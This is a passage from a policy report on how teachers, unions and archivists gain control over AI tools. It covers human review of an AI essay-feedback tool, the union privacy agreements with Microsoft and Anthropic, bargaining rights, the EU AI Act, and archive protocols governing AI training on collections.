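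The tutors in the Eedi trial were on call to supervise during lessons, while a teacher has to fit approval around her other work. Spending more time on it should help her catch errors, but it also removes much of the time saving the school bought the tool for. If she needs two hours to check the output properly, the result should be compared with two hours of marking by hand.

**Selective review.** Suppose the tool flags 200 of its 1,000 comments as doubtful, and these contain 70 of the 100 errors. The careless teacher from the earlier example, who fixes 60% of errors and spoils 8% of good comments, checks only those 200. She fixes 42 errors and creates about ten, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 6.8%, whereas checking everything raised it to 11.2%. If the flags are no better than chance, the 200 comments contain only about 20 errors, and she fixes 12 and creates about 14. Selective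 review therefore works only if somebody has tested the flags, and it does not catch errors the tool fails to flag.

Some agencies make staff justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green thinks researchers should test whether this helps. If only overrides need a reason, busy staff may accept every output to avoid the form. But a log can turn many small corrections into evidence about the system. Google and Eedi learned that pace was LearnLM's main weakness because they had kept and sorted every edit.

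For some tasks, these replies weaken Green's argument. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. A cataloguer can check an author's name against the title page in seconds, and a teacher can open the letter that a comment cites. In such cases, a person can reliably check a system that works much faster than they do. It is harder to check whether a comment will help a pupil learn, because the answer appears only in the pupil's later work.

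Green also defines human oversight narrowly, as judgement about a particular output when the algorithm produces it. The criticism therefore applies much more to correcting and approving comments than to switching off a feature or withdrawing the system. Green proposes instead that a public body justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and get public approval before using it. For the essay tool, the county would need to see tests of teachers working with the tool before any school relied on a teacher's approval.

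No published study appears to have tested directly whether teachers and archivists oversee AI better than engineers do, by giving both groups the same AI outputs and comparing the errors they fixed and introduced. The grading workshops included computer scientists, but they marked programming tests, so they were also subject experts.

### An override protocol for the essay tool

Gaube and colleagues' framework divides the work into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. At each level, people follow the same loop of monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding what to do and intervening. The table applies the framework to the essay tool.

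| Step | Teacher, during lessons | Engineer and archivist, every month | County compliance officer, every term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Flagged comments, and a few that have no flag | Edits sorted by reason, school and document | Complaints and reports from teachers and the company |
| Assess | Could this mislead or discourage the pupil? | Does the fault keep returning, and where does it start? | Does it break a rule or disadvantage a group of pupils? |
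| Decide | Alone, without asking permission | Together; if they disagree, the feature stays off | By written rules, within five working days |
| Intervene | Edit, delete, or switch off for the class | Remove a document, change instructions, or suspend a feature everywhere | Order a suspension, or recommend withdrawal |
| Record | A reason from a short list | The fault, the repair and the test it passed | A decision that schools can read |

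In Gaube and colleagues' worked example, a hiring manager uses an AI that scores recorded job interviews. The manager gets a warning when poor sound may have spoiled the transcript, because the score is least reliable then. The essay tool could similarly flag any comment that cites no document or relies on a badly scanned page. It could also alert the teacher when a pupil has tried twice and failed, since tutors in the Eedi trial mainly corrected pace.

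The hiring manager can ignore a score, but only the technician and the compliance officers can stop the system. The teacher should have more power than the hiring manager, because she can go back to marking by hand and stopping the tool would affect only one class. Restarting a feature should be harder than stopping it. For example, if the tool has confused two workhouses, the engineer should show the archivist that it now distinguishes them before any pupil uses it again.

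Gaube and colleagues also list what overseers need to do their job. They must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and they need the authority to act and an action that is practical at the time. Even a well-trained teacher lacks the relevant information if she sees a comment without its source, and she has no practical way to act at the time if she can switch off the tool only by emailing the company.

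The monthly review should include comments that teachers approved as well as those they changed. A second teacher and the archivist could judge 300 drafts, along with the versions that pupils received, without knowing which had been edited. At an error rate of 10%, about 30 of the drafts would be wrong, enough for a rough estimate of how many errors teachers catch. The same sample would show how often teachers introduce errors into good comments. If teachers were creating more errors than they fixed, the school could limit their review to flagged comments or improve the training.

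Teachers should also mark some essays each term without the tool, to stay in practice and to show that they could manage if the school had to withdraw it mid-year.

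## Contracts, bargaining and law that give educators enforceable rights

The essay company could remove the teacher's off switch in its next update unless a contract or a law prevents it. Few teachers can negotiate with a software company on their own, so teachers mostly depend on unions and legislators for enforceable rights. The largest recent attempt to win them is in the United States.

### From a seat at the table to signed agreements

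In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with about 1.8 million members, launched the National Academy for AI Instruction with its New York City branch, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies are providing $23 million over five years. The academy offers free AI training to the union's members and aims to reach more than 400,000 teachers by 2030, according to K-12 Dive.

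At that point the union wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies, according to Sparks (2026) in *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*. By 27 May 2026, its president, Randi Weingarten, was calling for bans on AI tools that elementary pupils use directly and on companion chatbots for under-16s, and for almost no screens before third grade. She also asked the federal government for teacher training and safety research independent of AI developers, although those developers fund the union's own academy. Sparks reports that the companies had been slow to accept the academy's privacy and safety standards because they would have had to change their products.

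Microsoft signed in September 2026 and Anthropic in November. New York City had announced a one-year moratorium on AI for most of its pupils a week before the Microsoft deal became public, and Los Angeles had also announced restrictions. A company that risks losing the country's two largest school districts has a good reason to offer better terms. The restrictions may therefore have given the union more leverage than being included in discussions had, though the timing is the only evidence for that.

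### What Microsoft agreed to

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a 31-page agreement with ten principles. The first bars Microsoft from using anything that pupils or teachers type into, upload to or receive from its educational AI products to train, benchmark or improve a model. The ban has no end date and also covers data Microsoft collected before signing. An exception lets Microsoft use the minimum data necessary to detect dangers such as self-harm, grooming or a security attack.

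Microsoft may also use telemetry, technical data without identifying details, to fix faults and improve products, but not to train generative models. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, doubts that removing names is enough. A pupil might upload an essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine, and a teacher might ask for help writing to a child whose parents split up after a trip to Maine. An AI tool that processed both could identify the child. Researchers have shown such re-identification with other people's data, but not yet with students'.

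The data ban closes off one of the easier ways for teachers to influence a model. Because the agreement treats teachers' corrections as protected data, Microsoft apparently could not sort them to find a product's weaknesses, as Google and Eedi did with their tutors' edits. Teachers could still report a fault in their own words, and protecting pupils' privacy probably justifies the restriction.

The fourth principle bars covered systems from making decisions for educators and students without "allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval". Microsoft must therefore make review possible, but nobody has to carry it out. The academy will teach educators not to let AI grade work without human review or automatically make disciplinary and placement decisions. Under another clause, the agreement imposes no obligations on school districts. Because people often approve AI outputs they have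 barely checked, the fourth principle is one of the weaker protections.

The rules on features that take actions are firmer, because they work even if nobody is paying attention. Schools must be able to switch off any feature that sends messages, submits work or buys things on a pupil's behalf. Any such feature that acts outside Microsoft's own systems, such as by entering a pupil's essay in an online competition, must be off until an administrator turns it on.

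Under the ninth principle, Microsoft must give notice before it activates a feature that collects new data, acts on its own or materially changes how the AI operates. The district's administrators can then disable the feature. A teacher who wanted it disabled would have to persuade an administrator, and the terms give neither of them a way to request a different feature. These powers are narrower than the principle's opening statement that educators, not vendors, decide how products evolve in classrooms.

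Microsoft must also publish a plain-language account of how its products generate outputs and where they fail, and a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the data used for training. The agreement does not define "sufficiently", so Microsoft could plausibly meet the requirement without disclosing which sources the developer left out and why, which an archivist would want to know.

The most unusual clause requires Microsoft to fund, within 12 months, a peer-reviewed study of how well AI products in schools work for different groups of students. The academy or an independent university chooses the researchers, who control the questions, methods and publication. Microsoft's staff may advise but cannot delay or edit the findings. These terms deal well with the conflict of interest that makes much company-funded research hard to trust. However, the researchers may find little suitable data, because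 the clause gives Microsoft no permission to collect sensitive details about students for the study.

### What happens after a breach

*Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the protections would take effect for every school district on 1 November 2026, even if the district did nothing. The signed text, however, describes districts that opt in, and according to Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*, districts can add the protections to new or existing agreements. A careful district would add them to its own contract, because the signed agreement lets it enforce them itself only once they are included there.

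If Microsoft trained a model on essays from a district that had added the terms, the district could seek damages, ask a court to order Microsoft to stop immediately, and cancel the contract if Microsoft failed to fix the problem. A district that had not added them would have to rely on its older contract, privacy law or the academy.

The academy's own procedure is slower:

1. It discusses the alleged breach with Microsoft in good faith.
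2. Microsoft gets a "reasonable" time to fix, or cure, the breach.
3. If they disagree about the breach or the repair, senior representatives of both sides consult.
4. If the breach continues, the academy or the AFT can remove Microsoft from the standard and announce it, usually after giving Microsoft five business days to comment.

They cannot remove Microsoft merely because a repair is unfinished if Microsoft is still working diligently on the repair. The academy can go straight to court to prevent serious continuing harm, including prohibited training. But the agreement has no rule on whether Microsoft would then have to retrain the model without the essays.

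Other parts of the agreement do set deadlines, giving Microsoft 72 hours to report a data breach, 30 days to fix a serious security flaw and 180 days to delete data on request. Mother Jones asked Smith twice what would happen if Microsoft failed to make a repair (*A teachers union and Microsoft just made an AI safety deal*, 2026). Smith pointed to the remedies in each district's contract, which vary, and said people mostly want the company to fix the problem rather than spend time with lawyers.

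### What the agreement leaves out

The agreement covers only generative AI products that a company designs and markets mainly for education. It excludes general-purpose software for writing, search, communication and office work, even when a school pays for it. A teacher who drafts comments with the AI assistant in ordinary office software would therefore get none of these protections, even if she entered the same essays as she would in a covered product.

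The academy has little power over what families read about the products. Microsoft must show it the draft guides and consider its feedback in good faith, but can publish the guides unchanged. Only the academy can complain about a failure to produce the guides, and only the academy and the AFT can complain about a failure to fund the equity study. Both kinds of complaint must go through the cure process.

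The agreement runs for two years, but Microsoft can leave the standard on 60 days' notice. The bans on selling school data and training on it would still apply after it left. Districts that had already added the terms to their contracts would presumably keep them until those contracts ended, while other districts would lose the chance to ask for them.

The agreement's largest omission is that it gives teachers no role in designing the products. No clause lets them decide what a tool is for, choose the examples it learns from or write a test it must pass before release. The agreement does well on the conditions for substantive participation that concern authority over classroom data, but poorly on timing, because Microsoft has already built the products. The other large American teachers' union, the National Education Association, accepted $325,000 from Microsoft partly so that educators could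 "inform the development" of its AI tools. That is closer to a role in design but sounds advisory.

### How Anthropic's terms differ

Anthropic's signed copy of the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* has the same definitions, two-year term and exclusion of general-purpose products. It took effect on 10 November 2026, according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026).

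Anthropic's agreement is narrower in practice because it applies only to Claude for Teachers, a product for educators. Its rules about features that act for pupils therefore have little effect for now. Education Week's *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (2026) reports that the training ban has an exception for certain research and safety data, whereas Microsoft's exception covers safety and security. It also reports that the agreement would not necessarily cover tools that other companies build with Claude models. If the essay company's tool used Claude, the agreement would probably not protect its customers.

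The protections apply automatically to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026). Districts have to opt in for future agreements. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026), which predates the union agreement, the company cannot impose important changes during a contract, but a district that renews accepts them by default. A district that renewed without reading the new terms might therefore lose protection.

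The standard works through agreements with schools and districts, so teachers who sign up on their own are in a different position. On its *Claude for Teachers* page, Anthropic promises never to train models on their conversations, but that promise does not give teachers the authority to share student records. In August 2026, Anthropic clarified that uploading student work might still break the federal law on student records unless the district had approved it. The National Education Policy Center published a complaint that the company was encouraging teachers to upload class rosters, diagnostic data and attendance records.

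OpenAI was still negotiating in November, and the union had no agreement with Google or Meta. Education Week reported that Google had just told schools they must accept student AI use to keep its search and document tools. A district that depends on those tools can hardly refuse, which is a strong reason to want terms that cover general-purpose products.

### The critics and the union's reply

Josh Golin, director of Fairplay, a group that campaigns on children and technology, welcomed the unions' effort but said they should never have had to make it. In Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*, Golin objects that the agreement makes schools enforce a contract when regulators should be doing the work, and that it avoids the question of whether pupils should use these products at all. Fairplay wants laws that state attorneys general and families could enforce, and a five-year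 pause on generative AI in schools.

The point about enforcement seems right, because a small district probably lacks staff who can audit Microsoft and would hesitate to sue its email supplier. Golin goes too far in saying there is no evidence that AI products teach children effectively, since pupils in the Eedi trial did about as well with a supervised AI tutor as with a human one. But those pupils were teenagers, and a qualified teacher checked every message, so the trial gives little reassurance about a seven-year-old using a chatbot alone.

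Weingarten replies that neither the federal government nor anyone else had stepped in, and that anything short of enforceable terms is "simply a wish list". AFT presents the contract as an addition to its campaign for bans and legislation. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the New York City branch, still supports the city's moratorium and wants trained teachers to examine AI products before it ends. The union's reply is a convincing defence of signing something in 2026, but it does not address Golin's fear that politicians will treat the contract as a reason to do nothing.

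Other critics object to the academy's funding. Cherkin and Champney, in *An Uncomfortable Union* (2026), compare AI companies paying for teacher training to a tobacco company funding courses on nicotine addiction. They note that the AFT took almost $11 million from the Gates Foundation between 2009 and 2014, then cut ties after members objected to the foundation's influence on teacher evaluation. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025) criticized the union for not publishing its contracts with the companies or a full account of the money.

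Weingarten says the companies have kept their promise not to influence the curriculum. The union also demanded bans on some of its funders' products less than a year after taking their money, which makes it hard to argue that the money silenced it. Critics who repeat others' objections should worry more about enforcement, because the academy holds many of the rights against Microsoft, which helps fund it. The AFT's separate power to remove a company and the districts' right to sue reduce this conflict of interest but do not eliminate it.

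### Bargaining with the employer

Teachers can also seek rights from the schools and colleges that employ them, and university staff have reason to try. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) surveyed 500 of its members at nearly 200 campuses for *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025), and 71% said that administrators overwhelmingly led decisions about AI, with little meaningful input from faculty, staff or students. People who felt ignored may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. Administrators might also describe how these decisions were made differently.

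AFT (2026) gives its branches model contract language on sharing decisions about AI policy, protecting jobs and intellectual property, and auditing generative AI systems. A right to audit could help a teacher who suspects that a tool marks some pupils down for their dialect. But the language is not binding until an employer signs it, and a college can let auditors examine a vendor's system only if its contract with the vendor allows that.

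The contracts that unions have won vary widely in strength. At Oregon State University, a committee with equal numbers from the union and the university discusses how generative AI affects working conditions. Heartland's faculty union won a stronger committee, which makes formal recommendations on AI tools and policies. The college must show it vendor contracts and data-collection rules on request. Teachers could then learn before a launch whether they had the right to switch a product off, though the college could still reject their advice.

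LEO-GLAM, a union of librarians, archivists and curators at the University of Michigan, has a 2025 to 2029 contract that lets members use their own professional judgement to decide the appropriate use of AI in their work. A cataloguer there could reject an AI's subject headings without asking a manager. The right covers how members do their own jobs, so it probably would not let them stop the university from buying a system or licensing a collection.

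In Massachusetts, unions are bargaining over whether schools use AI at all. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* calls for a moratorium on generative AI that pupils use directly. In a document included in the toolkit, the union's Somerville branch demands an immediate pause on generative AI and on AI that takes actions until the two sides have agreed on contract language and student policies. The branch would then involve everyone affected in choosing technology.

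Educators' right to bargain over AI depends largely on whether it is a *mandatory* subject of bargaining, meaning one that an employer may not refuse to negotiate. The Somerville branch asserts that it is, rather than a matter for the elected school committee. The branch has a fairly strong case where AI changes teachers' workload or evaluation, but whether thirteen-year-olds should use an essay tool is closer to education policy. Even on a mandatory subject, the employer does not have to agree to what the union proposes, and Massachusetts forbids public employees to strike.

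The association's sample request for information may achieve more in the short term, because a union needs this information before it can sensibly object to an employer's AI programs. A union can use the request to ask an employer to list every AI program in use or already chosen, what each one does, what data it collects and which employees do related work.

### Works councils in Germany

German law gives employees a stronger right over a narrower set of decisions. Staff in most private workplaces with at least five employees can elect a works council. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts also apply this rule to technology that can monitor employees, even if it was not designed to. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair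 makes a binding decision. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's cost.

If a private school in Hamburg bought the essay tool and its dashboard showed how many comments each teacher had edited, the council could delay the launch until the school agreed to hide those figures. It could not similarly block the launch over whether the tool gives pupils the answer. The right protects teachers as employees and protects teaching only indirectly.

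A works council's challenge can fail when the employer does not collect the data. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used their own accounts in a web browser, so the employer could not monitor them. State schools, where most German teachers work, have staff councils under separate laws, and the councils' powers differ from state to state.

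### The EU AI Act

Legislation can apply to systems that no union has bargained over. The EU AI Act classes several educational uses as *high-risk*: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. A tool that marks essays would normally be high-risk. The status of a tool that only comments on drafts is less clear, although the high-risk uses include evaluations that steer a pupil's learning.

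The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. The school, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the system seems to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the school must suspend its use and tell the provider. An off switch for the essay teacher would therefore be legally required rather than optional.

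These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the EU has banned the use of AI to infer the emotions of pupils or staff, except for medical or safety reasons. National authorities will enforce the high-risk rules, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A teacher can complain to an authority but cannot make it act.

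The Act also requires providers to use relevant and sufficiently representative training data. Providers decide how to meet that standard, subject to oversight by the authorities, and do not have to consult a teacher or archivist. England is outside the EU, so the essay company would have to comply only if it also offered the tool in the EU.

Some American states have passed narrower laws. AFT's list includes Illinois HB 1859, which bars college courses from using AI as their only source of instruction. The law protects the teacher's place in the course but gives the teacher no control over the AI.

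### The routes compared

| Route | Decisions covered | Binding force | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft agreement, within a district's contract | Classroom data, new features, actions taken for pupils, published information | Contract, with cancellation or damages for an uncured breach | The district |
| Microsoft agreement, the academy's own rights | The same standards, plus family guides and the equity study | Contract, with a cure process and a 60-day exit | The academy and the AFT |
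| Anthropic agreement | Data, oversight and information for Claude for Teachers | Contract; districts opt in for future agreements | Districts, the academy and the AFT |
| AFT model language | AI policy, audits, jobs and intellectual property | None until an employer signs | The union, after signing |
| Signed college contracts | From discussing AI to deciding how to use it in one's own work | Binding on the employer, though many promise only discussion | The union |
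| Massachusetts demands | Whether schools use AI, and how they choose it | None until agreed; the employer may have to negotiate | The union and the state labour board |
| German works council | Technology that can monitor staff | Veto until the two sides agree or a committee decides | The council and labour courts |
| EU AI Act | Design, data quality and human oversight of high-risk systems | Law, from 2 December 2027 | National authorities |

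None of these routes gives teachers a right to set a product's objective or select its training data. A county could write such a right into its purchasing contract. The county might require the essay company to try each major update with a few classes, then have the pupils write an essay without the tool and let teachers mark it. If the marks fell, the county could keep the old version. A single school would be unlikely to get such a clause, but a group of counties might, since Microsoft and Anthropic have now accepted common terms for thousands of schools.

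## Conditions that archives, libraries and museums set on AI use of their collections

Archives can bargain with AI developers as suppliers because they may hold material that developers want and cannot get elsewhere, whereas teachers bargain over AI as customers or employees. *Joining Forces*, from the University of Virginia Library, reports that AI companies have begun asking research libraries for unpublished letters, photographs, oral histories and manuscript drafts. A library can refuse these requests or attach terms. Terms that specify which documents a model may be trained on would give the library a form of control over training data that no teachers' agreement has yet secured.

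Developers also want librarians' descriptions of their collections. The Association of Research Libraries' *Research Library Collections and AI* (2026) reports that some companies send bots to copy collections and catalogues, while others propose partnerships. Only companies seeking partnerships have to discuss terms with the libraries.

### Looking up a letter and learning from it

Suppose a pupil asks an essay tool what workhouse inmates ate. With *retrieval*, the tool searches an archive's scans, finds a letter complaining about mouldy bread, and gives its text to the model along with the question. The tool can link its answer to the scan. If the archivist removes the letter from the search index, later answers will not draw on it.

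In *training*, software splits the letter into words and parts of words, and the model predicts each one from those before it. The software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right prediction more likely. Adjustments from the letter mix with those from millions of other documents. No single number contains the letter, and deleting the scan doesn't change the model. The dependable way to remove the letter's influence is to train the model again without it, which is very expensive for a leading model.

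Researchers can estimate how much a document contributed to a particular output, but as Authors Alliance points out, these methods give probabilities, not provenance in the archivist's sense. A developer can more easily log which documents it used for training. Such a log would show that a letter was in the training data, but not that a given sentence in the output came from it.

Retrieval is harder to distinguish from training when a search tool sends scans to a vendor's server, because the vendor may keep copies and train on them later. *UVA Archival AI Protocol Implementation Toolkit* (Lo, 2026) gives reviewers five questions for such cases, including whether the material goes to a server the institution does not control. If the answer to any question is "yes" or "unknown", reviewers treat the request as training. The toolkit restricts "embedding at scale" as well as training. Search tools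 often use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning, to find relevant pages, so an archive that adopts the rule should specify which embeddings it restricts.

### What the Virginia protocol demands

*The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol*, by the university librarian, Leo Lo (2026), sets out a core rule for any model from which a developer cannot remove material after training. The archive should refuse access unless it has an enforceable right to stop further use and the developer can trace outputs to individual items and credit them meaningfully. Lo borrows the reasoning from conservators, who avoid treatments that their successors could not undo.

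By default, the rule permits retrieval and small models that the archive can shut down and prohibits the training of general-purpose models. It covers an archive's catalogues as well as its documents. It does not directly govern material on deposit, content that publishers control, or public-domain items free of donor, community and ethical restrictions.

An archive that signs an agreement with a developer reserves five rights.

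| Right | What the archive can ask for | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the material | To name the collections a partner may use and exclude others | Changing the list later is a goal, not a minimum |
| Stopping further use | No new training runs or tests with the material, and its removal from the partner's search indexes | Models that have finished training stay as they are |
| Decommissioning | Destruction of a narrow model trained mainly on the archive's collections | Unlikely for large commercial models |
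| Audit | Evidence of which items the partner used, and how | Usually written reports and remote review |
| Compensation | Fees, scanning, staff time or access to tools | A share of revenue only where the archive has enough leverage |

Lo is inconsistent about decommissioning. The protocol's principles include a right to demand a model's destruction if the archive withdraws permission, but in the detailed terms Lo accepts that a large commercial developer is unlikely to agree to this. If the county archive's 40,000 scanned pages average 300 words each, they contain 12 million words, or about one word in every 83,000 of a trillion-word dataset. No company would scrap a leading model and every product that uses it over such a small share of the data, but a company might well agree to destroy a small model for reading Victorian handwriting.

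The audit right is also fairly weak. In most cases the archive would rely on the company's own account of what it did, and a company that had broken the agreement would have a strong reason to leave the breach out.

The clauses for gift agreements may prove to be the strongest part of the protocol. Under the standard clause, an archive may use a donor's papers in AI tools that it controls, and promises not to authorise training that breaks the core rule. A stricter clause rules out general-purpose training and requires the donor's written consent for any other model development. A new director who needs to close a deficit could drop a policy more easily than break a promise in a signed deed. The promise also helps in negotiations, because the archivist can truthfully tell a company that she has no right to agree to training the deed forbids.

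Most existing deeds don't mention AI. Under the toolkit, the default restrictions apply to collections covered by those deeds as a matter of policy. The archive doesn't need new consent from donors because it is refusing a use rather than claiming a new right.

Under the protocol, an archive could hold binding rights against a developer while its own archivists have only an advisory role. A governance group, which may be an archives committee or a general AI steering group with some archivists on it, reviews requests and recommends whether to approve them. Staff following the toolkit immediately send a company's request for training rights to the institution's senior leader and lawyers.

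### Free scanning in return for training rights

The developer of a general-purpose model might offer to scan 60,000 pages of a county archive's letters and case files at no charge, in return for keeping a copy of the scans and training on them.

The archivist starts by considering the scanning and the training rights separately. Lo warns that an archive with a backlog may otherwise give up long-term training rights in exchange for short-term relief. If scanning would cost £1 a page, the company's offer is worth £60,000, and she can ask whether she would sell the training rights for that sum. She also checks what the contract allows the company to do with its copy, because an agreement that never mentions AI may still permit training if it doesn't restrict later uses.

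She then classifies the request as training, because the company wants to make the letters part of a model that the archive cannot change. Next she checks rights and ethics, and excludes case files on people who may be alive. One family gave its letters in 1962 for "any educational purpose", and the toolkit advises her to send such wording to a lawyer because its drafters did not have AI training in mind.

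Under the core rule, she asks whether the company can trace an output to a particular letter and whether the archive would keep real control. She declines because the company can log the letters but cannot reliably trace outputs to them, and because the archive could stop the next training run but not change a finished model.

The protocol lists minimum terms for models that mix many sources, such as a ban on new training runs once the archive has objected. But those terms apply to a request only if traceability and control both seem possible, and current general-purpose models do not meet the traceability condition. The terms would therefore matter mainly if the archive made an exception, which it would have to justify in writing.

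The toolkit's template rejection letter invites the company to submit a revised proposal. The archivist could let the company's chatbot search the scans when a user asks a question, provided it links to each letter it uses. She could also offer the letters for training a narrow handwriting model, on the condition that the archive can later have the model destroyed. If the company isn't interested in either option, the 60,000 pages will stay in their boxes and few pupils will ever read them.

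OpenAI is digitising public-domain material from Oxford's Bodleian Libraries, including dissertations that were not previously online. In *Protecting what remains*, Minturn reports Lo saying that such work would take forever without AI companies' money. Boston's public library has been scanning French-language newspapers that immigrants from Quebec once read in New England. Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reports that demand for training data helps pay for projects like this, which librarians already wanted to do. For old newspapers that no donor has restricted, taking the money seems reasonable.

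An archive that accepts such an offer should be careful about how it charges. In *The Cost of Open by Default in the AI Era*, Metz, who works on library technology, criticises libraries that have taken one-time payments from Google for scanning their books, because a company can reuse the same data for every new model. Metz calls this a perpetual licence for a single entry fee. The county archive could license its pages for one named model, but it would then need audit rights that go beyond written assurances.

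### Harvard's million books

Harvard has taken almost the opposite approach with public-domain books. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 983,004 public-domain volumes that Google had scanned from Harvard's library. The dataset contains 242 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. The whole scanned collection includes works in more than 250 languages, and about 60% of its volumes date from 1820 to 1920.

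The documentation is unusually thorough. For each volume, users get the original machine-read text, a corrected version where suitable, and catalogue details. The team labels any information it generated with software. Cargnelutti and colleagues also disclose gaps, including 70,922 volumes they could not retrieve for reasons they did not fully understand. By comparison, when Famularo and Denton asked the Metropolitan Museum of Art for a documentation file on its open dataset, the museum referred them to its terms of use and web pages.

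Harvard restricted parts of its release. Anyone may use the catalogue data, but to download the text, users must share their contact details and accept terms that allow only noncommercial use, according to the Institutional Data Initiative's *Institutional Books 1.0* page. The team also held back the page images at first, hoping that making access slightly harder would help it build relationships with users. A second version followed in August 2026. *Institutional Books* (2026) says this version divides the text into sentences, sections and subtopics. The team published the software for both versions.

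Cargnelutti and colleagues argue that library collections could give models more varied and better-documented data than the mostly English web pages that developers usually use. Harvard Law School adds that companies will mine data whether or not libraries take part, so libraries should help shape the practice. The Norwegian experiment supports the argument about better data mainly for models trained from scratch. Harvard's books are also much older than the copyrighted texts that improved the models in that experiment.

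The noncommercial terms complicate the claim that public collections should improve the models the public uses, because commercial developers make most of those models. The terms favour universities and non-profits, which have less money for data. They also give Harvard some bargaining power, though not much, because Google made the scans and other libraries hold copies of many of the books. The team wants AI developers' work to benefit libraries in return, according to Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections*. Better machine-read text, for example, would help readers search the collection.

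A library could consistently follow both Harvard and Virginia, because Harvard released published books in the public domain, whereas Lo is mainly concerned with unpublished papers entrusted to an archive. Documents like the inmates' letters are difficult cases because they are unique and historically valuable but have no living donor to consult.

### Singers and speakers as decision-makers

Harvard and Virginia both leave the decision with the institution. A gallery in London and a broadcaster in New Zealand have tried to give the people whose voices are in the data more say in it.

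For *The Call*, an exhibition that opened at the Serpentine gallery in October 2024, the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote a songbook and recorded 15 choirs from across the United Kingdom singing from it. They used the recordings to train AI models for the exhibition. They and the gallery also experimented with a *data trust*, in which a trustee looks after data on behalf of the people who contributed it. The aim was to give the choirs a collective say in who else could use their recordings, and on what terms.

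The choirs knew what the recordings were for before they sang, so informed consent was much easier to get than it would be for an old collection. A trust can also negotiate for 15 choirs at once. A county archive could use a trust for new oral histories, but it would struggle to identify everyone with a claim to the workhouse letters.

In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days by asking people to read phrases aloud in Māori. It used the recordings to develop speech recognition. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori word for guardianship, Te Hiku looks after the data as a guardian rather than an owner, and people who want to use the data need its permission. The licence is meant to ensure that Māori benefit from what others build with their language. A similar licence would help a project like Masakhane, whose translation work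 companies can use for free.

The licence protects only Te Hiku's recordings, not the whole language. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech-recognition model it released in 2022, on audio from the web that included recordings labelled as Māori. Virginia's toolkit recommends a locally hosted copy of Whisper for transcribing oral histories. This recommendation is consistent with the protocol, which governs what happens to an archive's own material, not how developers obtained the data used to build the archive's tools.

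### Material that developers can get without asking

An archive has little control over material it has already put online. The Metropolitan Museum has offered data on hundreds of thousands of objects for unrestricted use since 2017, and Famularo and Denton report that the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on some of it. Lo told an audience in Virginia that institutions can control only what they have not yet opened or digitised.

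Terms of use can put developers who follow them at a disadvantage. KB, the national library of the Netherlands, lets developers use its public-domain material, but its agreements with publishers rule out AI training on the copyrighted newspapers it shows online. In *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests*, an online discussion that Padilla (2026) started among people who work with collections, KB curator Steven Claeyssens wrote that large companies appeared to have copied some of the newspapers anyway. The developers of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, asked what they could use and so got less material.

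Technical barriers help libraries keep their websites running. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill cut malicious requests by 81% in a week with a new way of detecting bots, according to ARL. But Metz thinks a company with enough money and determination will eventually get whatever is on the open web. When reviewing a donor contract that prohibited AI training, Metz saw only two ways to be sure of complying: take the papers offline, or make every reader accept legal terms.

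Another institution may also hold a copy and make a different decision. In early 2026 the US National Archives put millions of images of Nazi Party membership cards online. Germany's Federal Archives, which has the originals, restricts access to protect personal data. The newspaper Die Zeit used AI to extract names, birthplaces and other details from the American copies and launched a public search tool in April. metaarchivist points out in *Provenance Without Context* that the Virginia protocol had no effect because nobody needed an archive's permission.

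Die Zeit's tool also shows that the distinction between retrieval and training is a poor guide to some harms. The tool appears to use retrieval, which Lo prefers, and links each result to a card. Historians can use the link to check the record, but it also lets people look up their neighbours' grandparents in seconds. The database omits the cards' handwritten notes, which might explain an entry. A search tool that finds the exact page in the 1950s children's home files could expose a family more than training a model on that page among a billion others. The protocol's separate check on privacy and ethics therefore matters as much as its core rule.

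### A standard that nobody can meet

Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance makes the most detailed case against the protocol. Hansen welcomes its citation rules for retrieval but objects to applying a similar test to training. No current model can trace its outputs to individual documents as the protocol requires, so the rule effectively bans training. Hansen would restrict particular material that could harm someone rather than a whole category of technology.

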